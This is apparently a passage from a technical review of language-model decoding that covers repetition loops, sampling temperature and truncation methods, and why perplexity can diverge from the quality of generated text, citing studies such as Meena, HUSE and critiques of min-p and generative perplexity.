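The team tested the explanation by training small Transformers to find paths through a network. The start led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. At every point, the training paths moved toward the goal with a probability of 0.7 and returned to the start with a probability of 0.3. Choosing the right branch was hard because the model had to work out in advance where each branch ended. With greedy decoding, the trained model moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20%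 for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, it learned to choose the right one and the loops disappeared.

The feedback that Xu and colleagues described also appeared in the same task. Replacing one training path in 1,000 with an endless loop made the probability of returning to the start rise toward 1 as the model kept looping. Without those loops in the training data, the probability stayed roughly constant or fell. Rare loops in the training data can therefore make it much harder for a model to leave a loop, whatever started it.

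Small errors caused loops in a second version of the task, in which the training paths took all five branches equally often. The trained model gave some branches slightly more probability than others, and the most probable branch stayed the same between consecutive visits to the junction about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

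Here, however, even a perfect model could repeat the same wrong choice forever. It would give each branch a probability of exactly 0.2, and greedy decoding would loop if ties always went to the same branch. The loops therefore come partly from using greedy decoding when several options are equally good. They went away when the team changed the training paths to favour untried branches.

### Why a higher temperature hides the error

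Raising the temperature makes it more likely that the model will choose something other than the easy action. But it can't help the model tell the right hard action from the four wrong ones, since all five have the same probability. The table continues the example, assuming that every wrong choice leads back to the same decision:

| Temperature | Easy action | Right action | Average number of attempts |
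|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| Perfect model at 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The probability of the right action never exceeds one in six, however high the temperature. A real model would also sample many unsuitable tokens at very high temperatures.

Pipis and colleagues observed this effect in a version of their path-finding task whose training paths sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the trained model took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect model. It reached the goal within the token limit about 72% of the time, while a perfect model nearly always did. On the AIME problems, higher temperatures nearly eliminated looping in the OpenThinker3 students, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's.

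When the errors are small, temperature works much better. In the task with equally common branches, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to about 99%, and the paths were as short as a perfect model's.

### What scale and instruction tuning have changed

Larger models generally loop less, but size alone has not eliminated looping. Li and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with greedy decoding. Repetition fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then much more slowly beyond that size. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

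Instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with suitable answers, can help more. When Li and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 38.5% to 8.9%. When they used instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, it fell only to 36.8%. The improvement therefore depends partly on how repetitive the training answers are, not just on whether the model has learned to follow instructions.

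Repetition has become common again with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that several instruction-tuned models barely looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped often. Additional reinforcement learning made little difference in the one pair they could compare. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its greedy responses, and a version with additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

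*Circular Reasoning* (2026) also finds that repeated statements are common in reasoning models and negligible in base and instruction-tuned ones, although all three kinds can get stuck repeating digits. But it reports no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. Pipis and colleagues compared models within families under greedy decoding, while *Circular Reasoning* compared a wider range of models on LoopBench, a set of tasks designed to trigger loops. Differences in how developers trained those models could hide an effect of size. The choice of task also matters, since Qwen3-8B looped on 29.3% of LoopBench but on no more than 3.3% of two other benchmarks.

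Developers can also train directly against loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system for explaining financial software. The system got stuck in loops in 75–80% of its batch runs, and the researchers reduced the problem by training the model to prefer normal answers to ones that repeated a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Like unlikelihood training, this gives the model examples of what not to write, which ordinary next-token training on human text does not.

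*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (October 2026) reports the newest measurements, which use default sampling settings instead of greedy decoding. On prompts for ordinary prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama 3.1 8B looped 7% of the time. On prompts for structured output, such as data files, Qwen looped 21% of the time and Llama 16%. Rates for three other models ranged from 1% to 34%.

Loops therefore still occur in small open models at the settings people normally use. DRY, a sampling method meant to prevent them by penalising tokens that extend a repeated phrase, lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points. It also failed to stop many loops in structured text, because certain tokens common in such text interrupt the phrases it tracks, which limits the penalty. A modified version eliminated the loops that ran to the token limit in five models, with no further loss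 of reasoning accuracy.

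## Can a model predict text well and still write it badly?

A perfect model would write as well as people do under pure sampling, which involves no search. Real models are imperfect, and a tiny increase in loss can come with a large drop in the quality of their writing.

### Why adding junk costs so little

The expected loss exceeds its floor by KL(p ‖ q), the forward KL divergence. Swapping the human distribution p and the model q gives the reverse KL divergence:

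forward: KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ln p(x) − ln q(x)]

reverse: KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

The forward divergence is an average over human texts, and the reverse divergence is an average over the model's own texts. To see the difference, compare a model that writes like people 99% of the time and produces junk the other 1% with a model that never produces junk but leaves out 1% of what people write:

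| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% junk | 0.01 | Infinite |
| Leaves out 1% of human text | Infinite | 0.01 |

The junk-producing model gives each human text 99% of its true probability, so its forward divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Even if half of its output were junk, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69. The other model gives some human texts zero probability, which makes its loss infinite.

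Both divergences are zero for a perfect model, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't match the data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show this by fitting a single bell curve to data that form several clusters. Minimising the forward divergence stretches the curve over all the clusters and the empty space around them. Minimising either of two other measures of distance produces a curve that fits one cluster well and misses the rest.

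Developers can't train directly on the reverse divergence because they would need to know how likely people are to write each text the model produces, and nobody knows that. Training on the forward divergence requires only a collection of human texts.

### A good predictor that writes garbage 99% of the time

Theis and colleagues present an extreme case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Mix a good model g with a source of garbage b:

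q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 b(x)

99% of the texts this mixture produces are garbage. But it gives every text at least one hundredth of the probability that g does, so its loss on a text can exceed g's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds at most 0.0046 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 12.38 to 12.44. The losses of two models in Welleck and colleagues' experiment, which had perplexities of 25.42 and 25.64, differed by nearly twice as many nats per token.

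The mixture writes badly only when it has no prompt. Suppose g gives each token of a human prompt a probability of 8%, while the garbage source picks evenly from 50,000 tokens. Before the prompt, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of garbage. Each human token multiplies the odds of g by 4,000, so they are about 40 to 1 in favour of g after one token and 160,000 to 1 after two. The mixture would then continue the prompt almost exactly as g would. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing parts of an image. GPT-2's gibberish followed human prompts, so it needs another explanation.

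A poor predictor can also produce excellent samples. A program that stored a million human passages and printed one at random would write very well, but it would give any other passage zero probability. If it instead used a good model 1% of the time, its loss on any text would be at most 4.6 nats higher than that model's. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in image generators, where models with better likelihood often score slightly worse on FID, a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

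### One junk token in a hundred

A human-written prompt doesn't prevent a model from producing junk at later steps. Suppose a model follows the human distribution 99% of the time at each step and picks a junk token the other 1%. Every human token gets 99% of its true probability, so the loss rises by 0.01 nats per token and perplexity rises by about 1%. Yet only about 13% of 200-token texts (0.99^200) contain no junk.

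| Chance of junk per token | Increase in perplexity | Clean texts, 200 tokens | Clean texts, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 98% | 90% |

Reducing the junk rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers perplexity by less than 1%, which would be easy to overlook when comparing models. But readers would notice the change, because junk would no longer spoil most of the passages they read.

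Both examples follow from a general rule. If people never write junk, then

share of clean samples ≥ e^(−KL(p ‖ q))

where the divergence is the total for a whole text. The rule holds because sorting texts into "clean" and "junk" can't increase the divergence between two distributions, and for these two categories alone it is −ln of the model's clean share. The mixture and the junk-token model are the worst cases the rule allows, since e^(−4.6) is 1% and e^(−2.01) is 13%.

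The divergence would have to be at most 0.0007 nats per token to guarantee that half of a model's 1,000-token texts are clean. Nobody can check this from the loss, because estimates of the floor vary by far more than that. But a model with a larger divergence may still write well. Its only errors could be giving some good words too little probability and others too much, which raises the loss without producing any junk.

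### Does a model go astray on its own output?

The calculation assumes that the model carries on normally after a junk token, but it may not. Exposure bias is the claim that errors accumulate because a model learns from human-written text but then continues its own output. On this account, an odd token creates a context unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse and another odd token more likely. The ordinary loss can't measure this effect because it is computed only on human-written text.

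Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. A system that copies a driver, for example, may never have seen how to recover after drifting off the road. They report that errors accumulate in language models and lower the quality of the output, and that perplexity fails to capture this accumulation.

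*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) casts doubt on the claim that errors accumulate as a model writes. The paper tested a model on 100-token contexts of human text, the model's own output, shuffled tokens, and random tokens. If errors accumulated, the model should have written much better after human text and very badly after random tokens. The paper reports no steady deterioration of this kind and concludes that the effect may be subtler than people had assumed.

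One way to measure drift is to track how the entropy of generated text changes with length. A perfect model's entropy equals its loss on human text at every position. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), the entropy of each new word rose as the text got longer, for both GPT-2 and an older recurrent network. A constant rate of harmless junk tokens would not cause this rise. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives an upper limit on the gap between a model's entropy and its loss on human text. The limit grows faster than the length of the text, so in the worst case even a low loss does little to keep the gap small in long outputs.

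### Current base models under pure sampling

Cao, Valiant and Liang made the most extensive recent measurements in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). They tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and the model continued it by pure sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

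The models' loss per token stayed constant or fell slightly as human text went on, but the entropy per token kept rising in text they wrote themselves. For prose, this gap between entropy and loss was only slightly smaller in larger models. In the two newer families, a model ten times as large had a gap about 26% smaller for prose and 55% smaller for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose.

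Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. With a 0.1% chance of derailing at each step, 10% of texts would have derailed after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000. The chance of derailing falls with the number of training tokens m in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

where α describes how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. For the code, α is about 1.5, so eight times as much data halves the chance. For the stories it is about 1.1, and reducing the chance tenfold would take roughly 10 billion times as much data, because a larger collection of prose keeps introducing new rare words. The predictions roughly match the measurements, but three collections of text are too few to confirm the theory.

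The published samples from Qwen2.5 14B fail in several ways. The low-entropy samples include a long list of storm names and text copied from the training data, and the high-entropy ones are gibberish. Cao and colleagues describe the samples in between as high quality, but one of them gives a temperature as "1iq Celsius" and then another in the same sentence as "iqC". The first error may have led to the second.

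The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show how many of these passages readers would reject. MAUVE scores, which measure resemblance to human text, fell when the entropy was too high or too low. The team generated text with the full models but calculated its probabilities with compressed versions, which probably makes the entropy look slightly higher than it is.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally lowers entropy, in some large models to below the loss. This helps explain why chatbots write long, coherent answers even though large base models drift. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Both changes raise the loss on human text, so the models become worse predictors as their output becomes more stable. The tuned Llama 3 models were an exception, and the team suspects a problem with the tokenizer settings.

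### Truncation as undoing smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an account of why truncated sampling helps. They treat a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution P and a nearly even distribution U over the whole vocabulary:

q(x) = λP(x) + (1 − λ)U(x)

The evenly spread part of the model's distribution comes from smoothing. The loss is infinite if a word with zero predicted probability appears, so training leads the model to give every word a little probability. This lowers the loss, but it also means that sampling sometimes picks words that don't fit. Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by estimating which words have nonzero probability under P, the true distribution of text.

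Older language models that count word sequences show the effect clearly, because their developers add the smoothing on purpose. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Without smoothing, its text was locally coherent. With smoothing spread evenly across all words, a passage about a medical disorder became a string of unrelated words once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in its training data. This is a clear case of exposure bias, since the new context had never occurred in training either and the model's next prediction came only from the smoothing.

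If smoothing makes up at most 20% of the distribution and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, smoothing gives each token a probability of at most about 0.000004. Any token with a much higher probability must be a genuine option, but nucleus sampling often removes such tokens anyway. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next token, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes every other option, including the surnames of other people called Donald.

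The team proposed two alternatives. Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability above a fixed threshold ε. This works well after "Donald" but removes too much after "The", where thousands of words are possible and each is improbable. Eta sampling therefore lowers the threshold when the entropy H of the next token is high:

threshold = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

With ε = 0.0009, the threshold stays at 0.0009 until the entropy reaches 3.5 nats. At 7 nats it is only 0.000027.

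Hewitt and colleagues tested whether long texts stayed on track by showing people the opening of a document and the last 70 tokens of two continuations, then asking which ending more plausibly belonged to the same document. All the documents had at least 900 tokens. With GPT-2 Large, people chose the ending produced by eta sampling 53% of the time and the one produced by nucleus sampling 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference. In a smaller comparison, they preferred the human ending to the eta sampling one by 53% to 42%. Judging only the endings makes the task manageable but misses problems in the middle.

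Truncation can also make repetition worse. When a prompt ended with a phrase repeated several times, GPT-2 Large kept repeating it in 47% of continuations with nucleus sampling, 26% with eta sampling and 23% with epsilon sampling. Once the next word of the repeated phrase has more than 95% of the probability, nucleus sampling excludes every other word, so the model has to continue the repetition.

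### What truncation throws away

Under the smoothing account, most of what truncation removes should be junk. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, checked how often the next word in a human text was one that truncation would have removed. They used fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and averaged the results over five open models:

| Rule | Probability removed | Human tokens removed |
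|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

The two columns are almost the same, so the models give unlikely tokens about the right total probability, at least when the context is human text. This counts against the idea that the tail as a whole is too heavy. It also counts against a simple version of the smoothing account, which implies that writers would choose the removed tokens far less often than the models predict.

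A model may match how often a writer uses unusual words, say 8% of the time, but assign that probability to the wrong ones. Most of the unusual words it samples would then be unsuitable. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match doesn't rule out model error. The model's probabilities for unusual words may also become less reliable once it is continuing its own text.

Truncation reduces the junk a model adds, but it also excludes words that people use, particularly content words such as nouns and verbs. A model with a nucleus of 0.9 would therefore have infinite loss on almost any human passage of ordinary length if it were used as a predictor.

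This trade-off may be avoidable in theory. Cao and colleagues prove that a decoder could stabilise a model's entropy without raising its loss if it could predict how much entropy would follow each possible token. It would then lower the probability of tokens that tend to derail the text, while leaving other rare words available. Their procedure is not practical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step.

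### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which compares each token's probability with that of the most probable token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the top one. The threshold is 0.044 if the top token has a probability of 0.44, and 0.098 if it has a probability of 0.98. The aim is to allow variety when probability is spread over many tokens and to restrict the choice when one token is much more probable than the rest, even at high temperatures.

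Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10, and 54 participants passed the attention checks. These are the average quality ratings at the settings meant to give more diverse stories:

| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |

The paper originally concluded that min-p consistently scored higher than nucleus sampling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed its data and found that its first version had left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. They compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly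 better only on quality at a temperature of 3, compared with no truncation.

The original analysis pooled all the settings, including a nucleus of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Stories generated with that setting scored only 2.40 for diversity at a temperature of 1, which lowered the average for nucleus sampling. The ratings are also noisy. Sampling without truncation has no diversity setting, so it was the same in both halves of the study, yet at a temperature of 1 it scored 7.96 in one half and 7.55 in the other. That gap is larger than min-p's lead over nucleus sampling in the first row of the table.

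Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with complete stories and a less extreme nucleus setting, and say that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. They found that min-p beat the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings. Nguyen and colleagues' results on school mathematics with Mistral 7B show a similar pattern. At a temperature of 1.5, min-p solved 18.4% of the problems and nucleus sampling solved 0.7%, but at 0.7, min-p solved 35.2% and nucleus sampling 36.1%. Min-p is clearly useful for someone who wants a high temperature, but the ratings don't show that it produces better stories than the older methods at their best settings.

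Readers gave stories sampled without truncation at a temperature of 1 a score of 7.96, about as high as the min-p stories. This is the most interesting result in the table for judging whether pure sampling is still a problem. However, these were short stories written on request, so they don't show how well a base model would continue a long text.

Small differences between samplers also take a lot of computation to measure. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, note that for most truncation rules, when two are compared at any step, one keeps every token the other keeps. This let them run two samplers side by side that write the same text until a draw lands on a token only one of them allows. With Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics, min-p and nucleus sampling had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and 93.5% after 1,024. But accuracy differed by at most about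 2.4 percentage points within each of the eight pairs of samplers for which they measured it. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on the 2025 AIME problems.

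## Do models with lower perplexity write text that people prefer?

The best evidence that they do comes from Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained versions that differed in architecture, number of layers and length of training. They compared each version's perplexity on human conversations with crowdworkers' ratings of its replies.

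The workers decided whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. Answering "That's nice" to someone who says they love tennis makes sense but isn't specific. A chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of its replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. Asking about specificity stops a chatbot from scoring well with vague replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%.

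Workers held 100 conversations with each version of Meena. Perplexity explained 93% of the variance in the scores, and 94% when the team instead used a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, while people talking to each other scored 86%. The team suggested that lowering perplexity further could close much of this gap, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

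All these versions used the same decoder, which sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable one. Changing the decoder changed the ratings while the model and its perplexity stayed the same. Sampling 20 replies instead of one raised the score by about 10 percentage points. Switching to top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1 raised the best version's score from 72% to 74%, and adding a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. Choosing the most probable of 400 replies produced less sensible replies than choosing from 20, as we would expect from the likelihood trap.

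### Why the result may not carry over to other models

The versions of Meena were trained on the same conversations and used the same tokenizer and decoder. They differed mainly in how well they had learned the data, so a version that predicted better was probably better at most other things too. Models from different developers also differ in their training text, tokenizers and any later training. Preference training, for example, can improve a chatbot's answers while making it worse at predicting ordinary human text.

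A high correlation across a wide range of models is also weak evidence that perplexity can rank models that are close together. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 7% of the variance that perplexity left unexplained would mean a typical error of about 2.6 points, which is more than the team gained by switching to top-k sampling.

People also care about more than whether a reply makes sense and is specific. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft designed to keep users engaged over the long term, scored just 31% on those two qualities, although volunteers said its replies showed empathy and personality. The comparison is imperfect because XiaoIce had different raters and the test conditions may have hurt its performance. Adiwardana and colleagues list humour, empathy and deep reasoning among the qualities a broader measure could include.

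### What HUSE caught that perplexity missed

Occasional bad output barely affects a model's perplexity, and people who rate single texts can't tell whether the model keeps writing the same few things. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) devised HUSE to detect both problems, in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Holtzman and colleagues later used it to compare decoding methods.

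HUSE is based on a hypothetical classifier that is as accurate as possible at telling whether a person or the model wrote a text. The ideal score is twice this classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right.

The best possible guess depends on only two numbers, the text's probability under the human distribution, p(x), and its probability under the model, q(x). The classifier should guess "human" whenever p(x) is larger. Researchers can calculate q(x) but not p(x), so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5, and used the average rating in place of p(x). On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comments occurred. For each system, they took 100 human and 100 model sentences and classified each one as human or model based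 on the 16 sentences closest to it in typicality and log-probability per word.

The ideal score treats adding junk and leaving things out as equally serious, whereas perplexity does not. For 20-token sentences, the difference looks like this:

| Model | Ideal score | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Writes junk 10% of the time | 0.9 | Rises by 0.5% |
| Never writes 10% of human sentences | 0.9 | Becomes infinite |

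The team also calculated a quality score from the typicality ratings alone. Any further drop when the classifier can see the model's probabilities must come from a lack of variety, which gives a variety score of 1 + HUSE − quality:

| Task and method | HUSE | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, pure sampling | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Headlines, pure sampling | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
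| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, pure sampling | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, pure sampling | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

(Hashimoto and colleagues print 1.02 for the variety of the news sentences, but their formula gives 0.98.)

The story model's output was varied, but so badly written that the source of more than 92% of sentences could be identified from the ratings alone. The model's perplexity on human endings could not have shown how poor the writing was.

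Researchers often reported a model's perplexity alongside human ratings of its beam search output. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this makes a system look both varied and good, although its output is varied only under pure sampling and good only under beam search. Changing the temperature of the headline-generation model produced the same trade-off. Lowering it to 0.7 greatly improved the model's quality score but halved its HUSE, while the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same.

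The quality column is more relevant to what people prefer than HUSE itself, because someone reading a single headline doesn't notice that the model writes similar ones for other stories. Even so, the column measures whether a sentence seems typical, which is not quite the same as whether readers like it.

### One wrong bit in a long copy

HUSE deals with models that sometimes write a bad sentence. Perplexity can also fail to reveal a single mistake in a long text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones.

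Their proof relies on a theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) about Transformers with the usual ways of representing token order. If two long inputs end with the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities will be almost the same for both. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a model can copy a string of zeros of any length, always giving the correct bit a probability clearly above one half.
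2. Take a very long string of zeros and change one bit to a 1. The change affects only a tiny fraction of the input, so the model's probabilities hardly move.
3. With greedy decoding, the model therefore still writes nothing but zeros, and its copy is wrong.
4. Only one bit is wrong, however, and the loss is an average over all of them. The longer the string, the less that bit matters.

Suppose the model gives every correct zero a probability of 0.9999 and the 1 a probability of 0.0001. The mistake alone adds 9.2 nats to the total loss. In a string of 100 bits, the average loss is about 0.092 nats and the perplexity is 1.10. In a string of 10,000 bits, the average loss is about 0.001 nats and the perplexity is 1.001, which looks almost perfect. Veličković and colleagues also show that the training signal from such a string fades as its average loss approaches zero, so further training does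 little to correct the mistake.

They tested this with a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Both models had to copy strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

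Averaging loss over tokens can hide a serious error in prose, just as it can when a model copies thousands of zeros. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a long answer while adding almost nothing to its average loss.

### Accuracy and confidence

The other half of the paper doesn't depend on averaging over long texts. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is

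loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The first term is small when the model is confident and right. The second grows quickly when it is confident and wrong:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Correct answers under pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 68.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.534 | 89.6% |

A developer who used loss to choose between the models in the top and bottom rows would pick the one that is wrong twice as often. At 99.5% confidence, a model has to be right about 90.6% of the time to match the loss of the model that is right 80% of the time.

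The loss reflects a real flaw in the overconfident model. The model is 99.5% confident, so it should be wrong once in 200 questions, but it is wrong once in ten. Its probabilities would badly mislead someone who used them to decide when to check an answer. But people who only read the answers never see these probabilities. For them, the overconfident model is better with greedy decoding, where only accuracy matters, and also with pure sampling, as the last column shows.

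Underconfidence can also distort the comparison. A model that is right 90% of the time but assigns only 60% confidence to its predictions has a loss of 0.551. A less accurate but better calibrated model, which is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence, has a lower loss of 0.423.

Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and tested each one. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the more accurate copies tended to have higher loss, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

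This fits the result for Meena, whose test conversations came from the same kind of source as its training data. Perplexity is a better guide then than when a model has to do something its training did not cover. However, the task has a single right answer, so it doesn't directly measure style.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models with the same loss can also differ in what they can do. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) trained models on artificial text from sources whose entropy the researchers could calculate, so they knew when a model had almost reached the lowest possible loss. Most of these models learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. The researchers then tested how well the models' internal representations worked for classifying texts.

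Accuracy on the classification tasks kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Adding a training objective designed to make a model worse at these tasks could do so without changing its loss. Among models with equal loss, those whose loss changed least when their parameters changed slightly tended to do better.

These results concern what a model can learn next, not how well it writes. Two models that both reach the lowest possible loss have the same distribution, so they would write equally well with the same decoder. Real language models have higher loss than that, and two of them can have the same loss but different distributions. One might underestimate the probability of rare names while another occasionally produces junk, and readers would mind the junk more.

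Several papers from 2026 report similar mismatches in models that predict the next token:

- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models trained with different strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Models with lower loss tended to reason better after further training, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. The setting that minimised the loss was not always the best one for later performance.
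- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 layers on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks.
- *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two 130-million-parameter models whose losses differed by 0.017. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%. This is weak evidence, since models of this size perform close to chance on several of the tasks.

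All of these experiments measured accuracy on tasks, and no readers judged the models' writing. Most of the mismatches were also between models with fairly similar losses, so there could still be a strong trend over a wider range of losses.

### Using perplexity to score generated text

The perplexities discussed so far measure how well a model predicts human text. Researchers also use perplexity to have one model score text that another has written. This score, called generative perplexity, has become the standard one for diffusion language models, which start with random or hidden tokens and refine the whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Calculating the exact probability that these models give to a human text is usually impractical, so researchers generate samples and calculate their perplexity under an ordinary language model, typically GPT-2 Large.

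Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why this reversal matters. Let g be the distribution of generated texts and r the scoring model. The logarithm of generative perplexity is an average over g, which splits in the same way as the ordinary loss:

E_g[−ln r(x)] = H(g) + KL(g ‖ r)

(These are again totals for whole texts.) The entropy term is the same for every model in the ordinary loss, but here it is the entropy of the system under test, which can improve its score by writing less varied text. A system gets the best possible score by always printing the text to which r assigns the highest probability. GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to its own beam search output than to human writing, so a system that printed only such text would easily score better than people.

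Researchers knew that repetition could lower the score, and many also reported the entropy of the token frequencies within each text. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero, and a text with a rich vocabulary has a high one. Franca and Tong built four crude samplers to show that this safeguard fails. None of them involves any training:

- **Top-k:** draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
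- **Mirror:** does the same for half of the text, then repeats that half.
- **Periodic:** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency, again and again.
- **Phrase bank:** strings together common five-token phrases at random.

The table compares them with trained systems on a collection of web text. Higher is better for MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text:

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Token entropy (nats) | MAUVE (out of 100) |
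|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | 5.48 | 100 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 30.7 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.4 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 92.5 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.6 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.4 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 82.7 |

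The periodic sampler beats every trained system except CoBit-M, even though it produces only one text, which begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". Everything after the first 400 tokens is a repeat, which GPT-2 predicts easily. Token entropy is high because the text uses 400 different tokens about equally often, and it doesn't measure whether the samples differ from one another. On a second collection, of short news texts, a periodic sampler scored 29.4, well below the human text at 56.9 and the best trained system at 72.1.

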